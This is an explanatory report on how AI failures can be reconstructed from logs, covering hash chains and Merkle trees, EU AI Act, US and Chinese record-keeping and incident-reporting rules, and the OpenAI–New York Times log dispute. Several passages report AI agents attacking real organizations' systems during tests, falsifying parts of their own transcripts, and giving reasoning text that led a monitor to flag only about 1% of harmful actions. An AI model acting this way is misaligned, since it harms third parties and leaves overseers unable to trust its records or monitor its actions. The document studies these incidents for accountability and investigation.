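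Merkle trees already protect the web's certificates, which browsers use to check that they have reached the right site. According to *Right to History* (2026), public logs built with these trees now cover billions of certificates.

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested the method on agents' actions. Their system computes a root for every 100 actions, links it to the previous root and publishes the result on a public blockchain. Publishing cost $2.30 per 100,000 actions, and recording added about 48 millionths of a second to each action. In their tests, the system detected every deleted, edited or reordered entry and raised no false alarms. The researchers think a blockchain is most useful when the two sides have not agreed on anyone to trust. Otherwise, a timestamping service may be cheaper and simpler.

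The root protects the log only once the company has shared it with someone outside. If the company publishes a root every hour, it has 56 minutes to alter an answer logged at 20:04 before it publishes the 21:00 root. If it deletes an entry after that, outsiders can use the published root to show that something is missing, but not that the missing answer was "twenty".

### False and missing entries

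Hash chains and Merkle trees expose later changes to a log, but not entries that were false or missing from the start. If the software logs "two" when the app displayed "twenty", the chain will preserve the wrong answer. If the software logs nothing, the chain will have no gap to reveal the omission. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that their recorder doesn't guarantee completeness.

Zhao proposes comparing the log with a record that the agent doesn't write. In the email example, every external message must pass through a mail gateway, which keeps its own log. If the gateway delivered 41 emails and the agent's log shows 40, the agent's log is missing one. For the toothache answer, the user's own video could serve as the second record. If the pharmacy chain rents its model, its log and the developer's log can also be checked against each other.

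During a test in July 2026, OpenAI's agents used an improvised message board to coordinate an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In August, the evaluation nonprofit METR compared about 1,300 transcripts with a copy of the board for its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The investigators picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. They concluded that the transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

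The agents had also falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts. The falsifications METR found were small, obvious experiments, but it couldn't rule out better forgeries. The transcripts didn't include times for individual actions, so the investigators had to estimate them. They also had to rely partly on OpenAI's word that it had not redacted anything.

### Recorders in aircraft and cars

Investigators reconstruct an air crash from records instead of repeating it. Airliners carry a flight data recorder, which stores measurements such as altitude, speed and control positions, and a cockpit voice recorder. Investigators match the two recordings by time, then compare them with radar data, air traffic control recordings and the wreckage. Regulators specify which measurements the data recorder must store, and government investigators normally read the recorders after a major accident. An AI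 company usually decides what to log and searches the logs itself.

Most modern cars have an event data recorder, which saves speed, braking and other data from the seconds around a crash. Some cars also send data to the manufacturer, which can lead to a dispute over who has it.

*Benavides v. Tesla* arose from an April 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida. A Tesla using the Autopilot driver-assistance system went through an intersection at about 62 mph while its driver looked for a dropped phone. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and injured Dillon Angulo. Tesla said it didn't have key data from the moments before the crash. An expert for the plaintiffs then recovered the data from a chip in the car, and Tesla later said in court that a copy had been on its servers all along. Tesla called this an honest mistake.

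In August 2025, a jury found Tesla 33% responsible and ordered it to pay about $243 million. The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026 (Claims Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Tesla appealed, and in July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to throw out the judgment or reduce the punitive damages (Electrek, *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) filed its own brief against the verdict the same day and lists the appeal as pending.

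The plaintiffs could challenge Tesla's answer because the car held its own copy of the data. A chatbot user has no comparable record of the model version or the filter's decision. If a company says it found no record, an investigator should ask which databases it searched and how.

### How Cruise's report left out what its video showed

A company can also have a complete record of a failure but leave out part of it when describing what happened. On October 2, 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi hit her and stopped. It did not detect her underneath, so it then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

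Cruise had video of the dragging. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* describes a video call the next morning with the road-safety regulator NHTSA. Cruise's employees didn't mention the dragging, and technical problems kept that part of the video from playing. Cruise gave NHTSA a copy of the video the same day but left the dragging out of its written report.

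According to NHTSA's *Consent Order*, Cruise again left out that its vehicle had dragged a pedestrian in its ten-day report on October 11, and first included this on November 3. Cruise agreed to pay a $1.5 million civil penalty. It also admitted to providing a false record and paid a $500,000 criminal fine to resolve that charge.

A tamper-evident log would not have prevented this, because nobody altered the video. The regulator could discover the omission because it had both the recording and the report. In the toothache case, an investigator should likewise ask for the log entries, not just a letter summarizing them.

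### How Anthropic reconstructed its models' actions

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which the company's models entered real organizations' systems. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. The company had to work from transcripts when it investigated. It began its search on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, reviewed 141,006 test runs, and found three incidents within a day. The two affected organizations it had reached by July 30 had not noticed anything.

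In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a set that its first search had missed, which contained a fourth incident from January 2026. It then searched about 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

The transcripts included the models' reasoning text. In July, Anthropic took much of that text at face value and concluded that the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation. In September, the company said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said.

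Claude Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated. To test this explanation, Anthropic showed other copies of the model each result from the transcript on its own. These copies judged 79% of the results likely signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly recognized such signs in only 1% of its actions. The model could interpret the evidence correctly but rarely did so during its task.

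Anthropic also edited the transcript and let the model continue. At one point just before a harmful plan, clearer evidence that the internet was real raised the share of reruns in which Mythos 5 said it was real from about 11% to 88%. But the model still acted outside the test environment about as often as before, which suggests that its stated belief was not the main reason for its actions.

Claude Opus 4.7 failed for a different reason. Its reasoning text identified the target as a real company but treated the attack as allowed by the exercise. More evidence that the company was real had little effect. When Anthropic added a notice that access was not permitted, the share of reruns in which the model interacted with the target fell from about 69% to 23%. An investigator who had only the two models' actions could easily have missed that they failed for different reasons.

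Reasoning text can also mislead the people and systems that review it. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because the model's explanations led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake. When Anthropic removed the reasoning text, the monitor flagged about half. This is a reason for reviewers to judge the actions before reading the model's explanation.

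Anthropic still could not say what Mythos 5 had believed. When asked whether its actions might cause real harm, the model acknowledged that they might in 13% of its answers, or 27% when told that nobody would read them. Tools for examining the model's internal calculations gave weak signs of unstated doubts, but Anthropic considered those results inconclusive on their own. It also found no single cause in the model's training. It had not yet studied the fourth incident as closely, and METR had agreed to investigate all four independently.

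## Legal duties to log, keep and report

Anthropic could reconstruct what its models had done because it had kept hundreds of millions of transcripts. Some laws require companies to keep such records, but most cover only certain uses of AI. The EU AI Act has some of the most detailed logging rules, but they won't apply before December 2027.

### Which systems the EU rules cover

The AI Act requires logs only for systems it classifies as high-risk. Some of these are stand-alone systems, which Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes as used in fields such as biometrics, employment, education and migration. Others are embedded in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists examples such as software that sorts job applications, scores exams or assesses borrowers, and AI in robot-assisted surgery.

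A chatbot that answers general questions is usually outside these rules, even if many people ask it about medicines. Under the Act, classification depends on the system's intended purpose, as described in the company's instructions, advertising and technical documents. If a pharmacy chain advertises its chatbot as a way to work out a safe dose, the chatbot may count as a medical device, which would be high-risk if the law required an outside body to assess it. Borderline cases are hard to predict, and the Commission's guidelines on classification were still a draft in July 2026, according to Paul Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

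The Act gives different duties to providers and deployers. A provider puts a system on the market or into service under its own name, and a deployer uses one professionally. A pharmacy chain that puts its own brand on a chatbot is normally the provider, even if it rents the model from another company. A customer who asks the chatbot about a toothache is neither, and has no duty to keep or report anything.

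### What a high-risk system must record

Under the EU AI Act's *Article 12*, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The log has to include events that help people to:

- identify situations in which the system may be dangerous, or major changes that its original assessment did not foresee
- monitor the system after its release
- monitor its everyday operation by the deployer

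Article 12 of the EU AI Act doesn't mention prompts, answers, seeds or system prompts. The technical guide *Record-keeping*, from aai-institute, notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on what data to record, so each company has to work it out from the system's purpose and risks.

Suppose the toothache chatbot were high-risk and its log contained only "20:04, answer sent, no error". That entry would show that the software had worked, but not that the answer was dangerous. A regulator could reasonably argue that the log must include the answer, because nobody could identify the risk without it. The company might reply that the medical filter's risk score was enough, and the text of Article 12 doesn't settle which of them is right.

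Remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a street camera against a police database, is the only use with a fixed list of required log entries. The log must show when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, the input that led to a match, and who checked the result. An investigator could use these entries to examine a wrongful match. But the list doesn't require anyone to keep the image when the system fails to recognize a wanted person, so the log may be useless for measuring how often the system misses people.

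*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that even a log of inputs, outputs, times and model versions is not enough when people and AI work together on high-risk tasks. Many serious failures come from unclear roles or poor oversight. If a nurse approved the twenty tablets, for example, the investigator would want to know whether the nurse saw a warning and had the authority to reject the answer. This reading of Article 12 is demanding, but the article's requirement to support everyday monitoring gives it some basis.

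### Why six months may be too short

Providers must keep these logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months (activemind.legal, *Article 19*). Deployers have a matching duty (European Commission, *Article 26*). Both duties apply only to logs under the company's control, and data protection law can set a different period. Financial institutions keep the logs with the records that financial law already requires.

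Keeping logs for six months is enough to investigate a poisoning if somebody complains promptly, but if the user asks the question on March 1 and first sees a lawyer in October, the company may have lawfully deleted the log in September. The EU's new product liability rules, which cover software placed on the market after December 9, 2026, generally give injured people three years to bring a claim. The AI Act requires providers to keep a high-risk system's technical documentation for ten years, so an investigator could have a full description of how the chatbot was supposed to work but no record of what it told the user.

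The words "under their control" can also leave a gap. The pharmacy chain must keep the question and the displayed answer if its servers store them. The developer of the rented model may hold the original answer and the exact model version, but it isn't the provider of the chain's chatbot. The amended Act requires the two companies to agree in writing what information and technical access the developer will supply, so the chain should make sure this agreement covers logs.

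### When the duties begin

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, which were due to start on August 2, 2026. They will now apply from December 2, 2027 to stand-alone systems and from August 2, 2028 to those embedded in regulated products. The reasons given in the regulation are late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

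Older systems may be exempt from the rules for longer. If a company lawfully puts a hiring system on the market in November 2027, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case.

The Commission could also narrow the logging duty for medical devices before it takes effect. By August 2, 2027, it must specify where existing product law already gives equal or better protection. It may then limit specific requirements of the AI Act for those products, including those in Articles 12 and 19.

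The EU AI Act's *Article 73*, which requires incident reports, has applied since August 2, 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the amendments postponed the article that defines those systems. Until December 2027, Article 73 probably does not clearly apply to any system.

### Reporting a serious incident

A serious incident is one in which an AI system directly or indirectly causes death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. The provider must report it as soon as it has established a causal link or a reasonable likelihood of one. The latest it can do so, counting from when it learns of the incident, is:

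- two days for disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement, which affects people in several EU countries
- ten days for a death
- 15 days for other serious incidents

If the provider doesn't have all the facts by then, it can send an incomplete report and finish it later. Reports normally go to the authority in the country where the incident happened. But if one company made both the model and the high-risk system built on it, the report usually goes to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises powerful AI models.

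The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) interprets serious harm to health to include an illness that requires a hospital stay. The cause can be indirect, as when an AI system misreads a scan and a doctor then chooses the wrong treatment. However, the draft excludes harm caused by a user's unexpected error. A company's duty to report a poisoning could therefore depend on whether the user typed 500 mg or 50 mg, and the company may be unable to check this without a log.

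A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the provider, then the authorities and any importer or distributor. In its draft, the Commission interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours. If the provider doesn't answer within that time, the deployer takes over the provider's reporting duties.

Article 73 also protects evidence. A provider must investigate without delay, but it may not alter the system before informing the authorities if the change could affect later findings about the cause. The European Commission's draft guidance interprets this broadly, listing updating software, changing configurations, disabling monitoring tools and editing log files among the alterations that could count.

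For a high-risk chatbot, a new system prompt that suppressed "twenty" could fall under this rule. The company could still act quickly, because it only has to inform the authorities, not get their permission. But Article 73 doesn't expressly require it to save a copy of the faulty version. If the authorities don't ask for one, the company could report the change and make it without keeping a version that anyone could test.

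### What developers of powerful models must report

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic have separate duties for their models, whether or not the chatbots built on them are high-risk. These duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category for the most capable models. The Act presumes a model is in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes the main duty, which is to "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures. The information goes to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. Reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

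A voluntary code of practice, separate from the one on marking AI content, gives more detail. Its reporting deadlines resemble those in Article 73, but it adds a five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches, such as the theft of a model's weights. A report should include an analysis of the outputs that led to the harm, the inputs that produced them and any safeguards that failed. The company should keep its documentation for at least five years.

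That is much closer to what an investigator of the toothache case would need, but the company has to learn about the incident first. The code doesn't require it to store every conversation in case one turns out to be harmful. If the company deleted the chat before the user complained, the report it keeps for five years might not include the AI's answer.

OpenAI disclosed the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face to the AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. This concern is reasonable because the definition of a serious incident depends on harm. An agent's escape from a test could be an important warning but not a serious incident if it caused no serious damage.

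The Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about how many incidents happened, where they affected the EU and how the companies changed their safety practices, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. An open letter summarized in the same newsletter warns that the most demanding rules depend on companies' own declarations, and calls for the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations.

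### Unfinished standards and guidance

Engineers may eventually get a more precise list of what to log from ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard for logging in AI systems. It covers the capabilities a logging system needs and how to structure the information. In 2025 it was still a draft, open to votes and comments from national standards bodies. Once it is published, a company that follows it would be legally presumed to comply with Article 12 only if the EU also adopts it as a European standard and lists it in its Official Journal.

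The guidance on incidents is also late. The AI Act required the Commission to issue it by August 2, 2025. The European Commission's *AI Act* (2025), a notice published on September 26, announced a draft and a reporting template and invited comments until November 7. The Commission does not appear to have published a final version as of early December 2026. Parts of the draft are unfinished, including the list of changes that count as altering a system, which ends in an ellipsis. Companies can use the draft to prepare, but they shouldn't treat its 24-hour limits as settled law.

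### Rules in the United States and China

Several rules already apply elsewhere, though they cover different companies and records. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover the most powerful AI models, and California's civil rights regulations cover automated employment decisions. China's measures on labeling AI-generated content include a logging rule. US stockbrokers must follow Rule 17a-4 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and FINRA, the industry body that supervises them, has published advice on generative AI.

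| Rule | Who must act | What they must keep or report | Period | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations | Report critical safety incidents to the state | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | January 1, 2026 |
| California employment regulations | Employers with at least five employees | Keep personnel records and data from automated decisions | Four years | October 1, 2025 |
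| RAISE Act | Large developers of the most powerful models | Report safety incidents to the state | 72 hours | January 1, 2027 |
| China's labeling measures | Services that supply content without a visible label at a user's request | Keep logs, including who received the content | Six months | September 1, 2025 |
| SEC Rule 17a-4 | Stockbrokers | Keep communications about their business | Three years for most | Long-standing |
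| FINRA's 2026 oversight report | Stockbrokers, as advice | Consider logging prompts, outputs and model versions | None given | Published December 2025 |

SB 53 is mainly a reporting law and doesn't require a log of ordinary conversations. The critical safety incidents it covers include injuries caused by loss of control of a model and harm from catastrophic risks. The law defines catastrophic risks as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. If a model working normally gave one person a wrong dose, the incident wouldn't qualify. A developer that leaves sensitive details out of its published safety documents must keep the full text for five years.

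California's employment regulations are more useful for reconstructing an individual decision. If software rejects a job applicant because of a low score, the employer must keep the data the system used and the result it produced. An applicant who discovers a pattern of discrimination two years later may still be able to obtain the score, whereas the log of a similar decision could be gone under the EU's six-month minimum.

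China's labeling measures require services to record who received unlabeled content, but don't explicitly require them to keep the content itself. China's Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to keep network logs for at least six months. Those logs cover network operation and security, so they may show that a user connected to a chatbot at 20:04 but not what the chatbot answered.

FINRA's list comes closest to the records an investigator would want, because the prompt, output and model version can help show that a failure occurred and what produced it. But the list is advice and creates no new legal duty. Rule 17a-4 is binding and probably applies when a broker's chatbot answers a customer's question about an investment. If it does, the broker must keep the answer even if it is correct, so the records aren't limited to known failures.

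### Would anyone have to record the dangerous dose?

Suppose the person with toothache lives in the EU, takes the twenty tablets and spends a week in hospital. If a general chatbot gave the answer, the AI Act's logging rules don't require anyone to have recorded or kept it. The model's developer may still have to report the poisoning to the AI Office if the model has systemic risk and the developer learns that the answer led to the poisoning. If nobody kept the answer, anyone investigating that report might have to rely on the user's screenshot.

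If the pharmacy chain sold the chatbot as a dosing tool and it counted as a high-risk medical device, the logging duty would start in August 2028. The chain would then have to keep its log for at least six months, unless an exemption applied. It would report the poisoning under the EU's existing medical device rules, because Article 73 limits AI Act reports about such devices to breaches of fundamental rights.

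If the user notices the mistake and takes two tablets, nobody suffers serious harm, so there is no serious incident to report. This is true even if the chatbot gave the same answer to 900 other people who also ignored it. Reports made under these rules are therefore a poor guide to how common a dangerous answer is, because their number depends on how many people followed the advice and became ill, and on whether anyone connected the illness with the chatbot.

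### The duty to delete personal data

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), companies may collect only the personal data they need for a stated purpose, and may not keep it in identifiable form for longer than that purpose requires. Health information has extra protection, which can cover a question about toothache and painkillers linked to a user's account. The GDPR continues to apply to personal data in these logs under the amended AI Act.

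For a high-risk system, the two laws can be reconciled. A legal duty to keep a log can be a lawful reason to store personal data, and the GDPR's right to erasure doesn't cover data that a company needs to meet that duty or for legal claims. The company must still limit what it logs and who can read the log.

The AI Act imposes no logging duty on the makers of ordinary chatbots, so they would need another lawful reason to keep conversations, such as investigating safety failures. They would also have to justify how long they keep them, and the GDPR sets no fixed number of days. Deleting every chat after 30 days may protect users' privacy but also destroy the only complete record of a dangerous answer.

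If a company no longer needs a user's data but the user needs it for a legal claim, the GDPR allows the user to ask the company to keep it instead of deleting it. The company must then store the data and largely stop using it for anything else. Somebody harmed by a chatbot should therefore make this request before asking the company to erase the account or conversation.

The amended AI Act allows companies to use sensitive data, such as people's ethnicity, to find and correct bias in an AI system if they have no adequate alternative. They must delete the data once they have corrected the bias, or sooner if its retention period ends. This protects the people in the dataset, but an outsider may then be unable to repeat the original measurement. The company can preserve part of the evidence by keeping statistics that don't identify anyone, along with the test method and the faulty version of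 the system.

A law could treat logs in a similar way by setting different periods for different records:

- Companies could keep system prompts, filter rules and model versions for years, because these normally contain no personal data.
- They could encrypt full conversations, keep them for six months and open them only to investigate a complaint or an incident.
- When somebody reports a harmful answer, they could keep that conversation until the case ends.
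- They could keep a small random sample of answers for longer, after removing names and other identifying details.

The random sample would show how common a failure was. If the chatbot answered the toothache question a million times and the company kept one answer in 100, the sample would contain 10,000 answers. At the earlier rate of one in 1,100, about nine of them would be "twenty". Nine failures would put the true rate between about one in 2,400 and one in 590. But the sample would have only a 1% chance of containing a particular user's answer, so it couldn't replace the full log in that user's case.

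Keeping only a hash of each answer could still compromise privacy, because anyone with the hash of a short answer could hash guesses such as "Take one tablet" and "Take two tablets" until one matched. To prevent this, the company can add a long random number to each answer before hashing it, and store that number separately. It could then delete the text after six months and still confirm an exact copy that the user had saved, as long as it kept the random number.

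## Getting access to logs a company holds

A log can help an outsider only if the company keeps it and hands it over. If a company won't do so voluntarily, a court or regulator may be able to compel it. The longest public dispute over chatbot logs is between OpenAI and several news publishers, including the New York Times, which sued for copyright infringement in December 2023. OpenAI objected that the Times had used contrived prompts to obtain its examples of copied articles, so the publishers sought the logs as evidence of what ChatGPT had given real users.

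### The order to stop deleting conversations

OpenAI normally erases a chat from its systems within 30 days after a user deletes it. In January 2025, the publishers complained that OpenAI was destroying evidence this way. On May 13, Ona Wang, the magistrate judge who handles disputes over evidence in the case, ordered OpenAI to keep all the output logs it would otherwise delete from then on.

OpenAI replied that it was already keeping tens of billions of conversations, so the deleted ones would add little. The judge answered in her *Order* of May 16 (Wang, 2025) that this argument assumed the deleted conversations were like the rest. She had earlier given the example of a user who uses ChatGPT to get around the Times's paywall, hears about the lawsuit and asks OpenAI to delete everything.

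A larger sample can't correct this kind of bias. Suppose users keep 90% of conversations, and one in 100,000 of those contains a copied article. They delete the other 10%, of which one in 10,000 contains one. The true rate is:

overall rate = 0.9 × (1 in 100,000) + 0.1 × (10 in 100,000) = 1.9 in 100,000

Someone who searched every conversation that users had kept would find a rate of only 1 in 100,000, about half the true one.

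OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) explains that the order didn't cover ChatGPT Enterprise or ChatGPT Edu. The order also didn't affect business customers with a "zero data retention" agreement, because OpenAI never logs their prompts or answers.

OpenAI's duty to keep new conversations ended on September 26, 2025. It still had to keep the conversations it had already set aside, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. According to TechRound, it had also preserved data linked to more than 90 websites that the publishers had flagged.

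### How 1.4 billion conversations became 20 million

In a December appeal, OpenAI (2025) explained why it couldn't simply search for the publishers' articles. It compresses conversations for long-term storage, which leaves only a few details, such as the date, searchable. To find every mention of the New York Times, it would have to decompress billions of conversations.

The two sides therefore agreed to take a sample. In May 2025, the publishers proposed more than 1.4 billion conversations. They later asked for 120 million and eventually accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million. The publishers picked the conversations from a list OpenAI had given them, and OpenAI began to decompress the conversations and remove identifying details.

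In October, the publishers asked for the whole sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI wanted to search it and hand over only the relevant ones. The publishers and their expert had estimated that 0.001% to 0.006% of ChatGPT conversations were relevant, which would be 200 to 1,200 conversations in the sample. OpenAI argued that the publishers could study the rest through statistics, without reading people's private messages.

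This would have protected users better, but the publishers would have had little chance of finding out what the search had missed. Suppose they had read 3,000 randomly chosen conversations that the search had not returned and found no copied articles. By the rule of three, up to 0.1% of those unreturned conversations, or about 20,000, could still contain one. That is far more than the search was supposed to find.

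Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over the entire sample in November 2025, and on December 3 she refused to reconsider. She found that conversations without copied articles were relevant too, because OpenAI's fair use defense depends partly on what people use ChatGPT for. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her orders on January 5, 2026. Wang had rejected OpenAI's proposal to produce only the results of a search, according to the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. Stein noted that OpenAI had cited no case requiring a court to choose the least burdensome option.

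### The privacy of people outside the lawsuit

The people who wrote the 20 million conversations had no part in the case and no opportunity to object. OpenAI pointed out that its software removed names, contact details and identifying numbers but was not designed to remove everything private. A conversation about somebody's immigration status or finances is still private without a name, and it may still identify the person. For example, the user with toothache might mention being the only vet on a small island.

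OpenAI also accused the court of inconsistency, because Wang had refused to make the Times hand over its employees' chats with a tool built on OpenAI's models. The Times had claimed the legal protection that reporters have for their work.

Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) lists three safeguards that Wang relied on: the reduction from tens of billions of conversations to 20 million, the removal of identifying details, and a court order restricting how the parties could use the data. Stein added that users had given their conversations to OpenAI voluntarily, so their privacy interest was weaker than that of people whose phone calls the government had secretly recorded. That argument would be less convincing for users who had deleted their chats, since they had tried to withdraw what they had shared.

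### Redactions that defeat a search

OpenAI delivered the sample on December 15, 2025, after an AI tool had made more than 19 billion redactions. Wang put this at over a thousand per conversation and called the data "unusable". OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions on January 22, a week before the deadline for gathering evidence. In their later request for sanctions, the publishers say that even this version hid some of their names and web addresses (News Plaintiffs, 2026).

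Such redactions can make a search miss evidence that is there. If the software replaces "nytimes.com" with a black bar, somebody searching for that address will miss a conversation that copies an entire article. An investigator looking for dangerous doses would have the same problem if the software hid the names of medicines. The company could avoid this by searching the original text and marking the matches before redacting it. It could also replace each person's name with its own code, used throughout, and leave the names of organizations and products visible.

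Particle's *OpenAI Faces Sanctions Fight Over ChatGPT Logs*, a news summary, says that court filings also describe OpenAI hashing the conversations' identifiers. This can protect users, but without a table linking the old identifiers to the new ones, the recipient can't tell whether each requested conversation arrived or whether the company sent a different one. A neutral expert could hold the table and answer such questions without revealing who the users were.

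### Another 88 million conversations, and a request for sanctions

On March 9, 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more logs. Whitford and Rubenfeld (2026), in *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases*, describe them as "recently discovered" and anonymous. According to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026), the logs date from before OpenAI introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected books and articles. They could therefore show how often ChatGPT copied articles before the filter, but not after it.

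The publishers say OpenAI had assembled most of this collection, 78 million conversations with identifying details removed, by June 2023. OpenAI had opposed handing it over, calling it incomplete and unrepresentative. In May 2026, OpenAI told the publishers that they had been able to inspect the same data since April 2025, on a computer it had set up for a different purpose.

In July 2026, the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI. News Plaintiffs allege that it:

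- deleted billions of ChatGPT conversations and almost all its API logs after the Times sued
- continued to delete conversations after the order of May 2025
- replaced more than a million conversations in the sample because it had deleted the ones the publishers chose
- replaced another 731,402 because of what it called a processing error
- told the court that it had no means of searching large sets of logs, although it had already built tools to do so

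These are one side's claims, and much of the testimony behind them is redacted in the public version of the filing. At least one number is also doubtful. The publishers say each group of replacements made up 5% of the sample, but 731,402 is less than 4% of 20 million. The two groups together come to roughly 9% by the publishers' own numbers.

The replacements could bias the sample, depending on why the originals were missing. If a technical fault removed them at random, the replacements should contain about as many copied articles as the originals. But if users had deleted the originals, the sample could underestimate the copying, as Wang had feared. With only 200 to 1,200 relevant conversations in 20 million, even a small biased loss could remove many of them. The publishers' expert says the final sample contains too few conversations in which ChatGPT searched the web for current articles.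 A company that has to replace part of a sample should record each original's date, why it was missing and which features the user had turned on, so that the other side can test for this kind of bias.

The publishers want the court to stop OpenAI from relying on the 20 million conversations and to accept as fact that ChatGPT copied their work on a large scale. US courts can presume that lost electronic evidence was unfavorable to the party that lost it if that party intended to keep it from the other side. If OpenAI failed to save the conversations but had no such intent, the court can still order measures, but only those needed to repair the damage.

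OpenAI responded in August that the publishers were trying to "rewrite history" and find an "end run around proving their case", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026). It said it had spent hundreds of hours and millions of dollars providing evidence. Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026) adds that OpenAI considers the disputed practices routine for a heavily contested case. OpenAI says in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* that it complied with the order to produce the 20 million conversations, and it accuses the Times of deleting evidence of the newspaper's own use of OpenAI's models.

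Wang had put off an earlier request for sanctions in March. OpenAI's timeline of the case includes filings up to October 2026 but no decision on the July request, which was apparently still pending in early December.

### The European Commission's order to X

Regulators can order a company to keep evidence before knowing which evidence they will need. On January 8, 2026, the European Commission told the social network X to keep all internal documents and data about its chatbot Grok until the end of 2026. Users had been asking Grok to undress women and children in photographs, and it had published the resulting images on X.

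The legal basis is the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates large online platforms. Article 72 lets the Commission order a platform to keep any documents needed to check whether it follows the law. A platform that ignores the order risks a fine of up to 1% of its worldwide annual turnover. The Commission had already ordered X in January 2025 to keep documents about changes to its recommendation algorithms, and it presented the Grok order as an extension of the earlier order.

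Wang's order concerned ChatGPT's outputs, which can show what users received. The Commission's order covers internal documents, which could show who approved Grok's image feature, what its engineers knew about the risks and when they changed the filters. The Commission's public description doesn't make clear whether "data" includes every image Grok generated and the request behind it. An investigator measuring how often Grok produced illegal images would also need those images and requests, or at least a random sample of them.

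On January 26, the Commission opened a formal investigation into whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its platform in the EU. The Commission can now demand the documents X was ordered to preserve. X's duty to preserve them ends on December 31, 2026, unless the Commission extends the order again.

### What a retention order can save

A retention order doesn't give an investigator any data by itself, and it can't bring back what a company has already erased. Its value depends on what still exists when it arrives. For a company that deletes chats on the schedule OpenAI describes, the result would be roughly this:

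| Record | What the order can do |
|---|---|
| A chat still in the user's account | Keep the company's copy even if the user later deletes the chat |
| A chat the user deleted ten days ago | Save it, if the company acts before the 30 days are over |
| A chat the user deleted three months ago | Nothing, unless another copy exists |
| A conversation the company never logged | Nothing |
| The model version and system prompt | Save them only if the order covers them and the company still has them |

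Because of the 30-day delay, chats that users had deleted in the second half of April 2025 were still on OpenAI's systems when Wang issued her order on May 13, so the preserved data can start in April.

A broad order also takes time to carry out, because the company has to find and stop every automatic deletion process. Whoever issues the order should name the types of record it covers and ask the company to confirm in writing when each deletion process stopped. Otherwise, an investigator may learn that records are missing only months later, when the company tries to produce them.

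### When a user has been injured or has died

Somebody who took twenty tablets on a chatbot's advice needs one particular conversation, which a random sample would almost certainly miss.

The user can usually download the conversation from the account, but the download won't include the system prompt, the filter's decision or the exact model version. In the United States, the user would normally have to sue to get those records, requesting them through discovery, in which each side can demand relevant evidence from the other. The company's duty to keep the evidence can begin before the lawsuit, once it knows or should know that one is likely. An injured user should therefore write to the company at once, give the time of the conversation and the account's email address, and ask it to keep all related records.

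Families have a harder task because they may not be able to open the account. In the EU, people have a right to a copy of their personal data, but the GDPR doesn't apply to dead people's data, and each country can make its own rules for it.

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025, found his ChatGPT conversations on his phone and had more than 3,000 pages of them when they sued OpenAI that August. OpenAI responded in November that the complaint quoted selected passages that needed more context. It gave the court the transcripts under seal, so the public can't read them. The two sides disagreed about what the conversations meant, but the court could read them in full.

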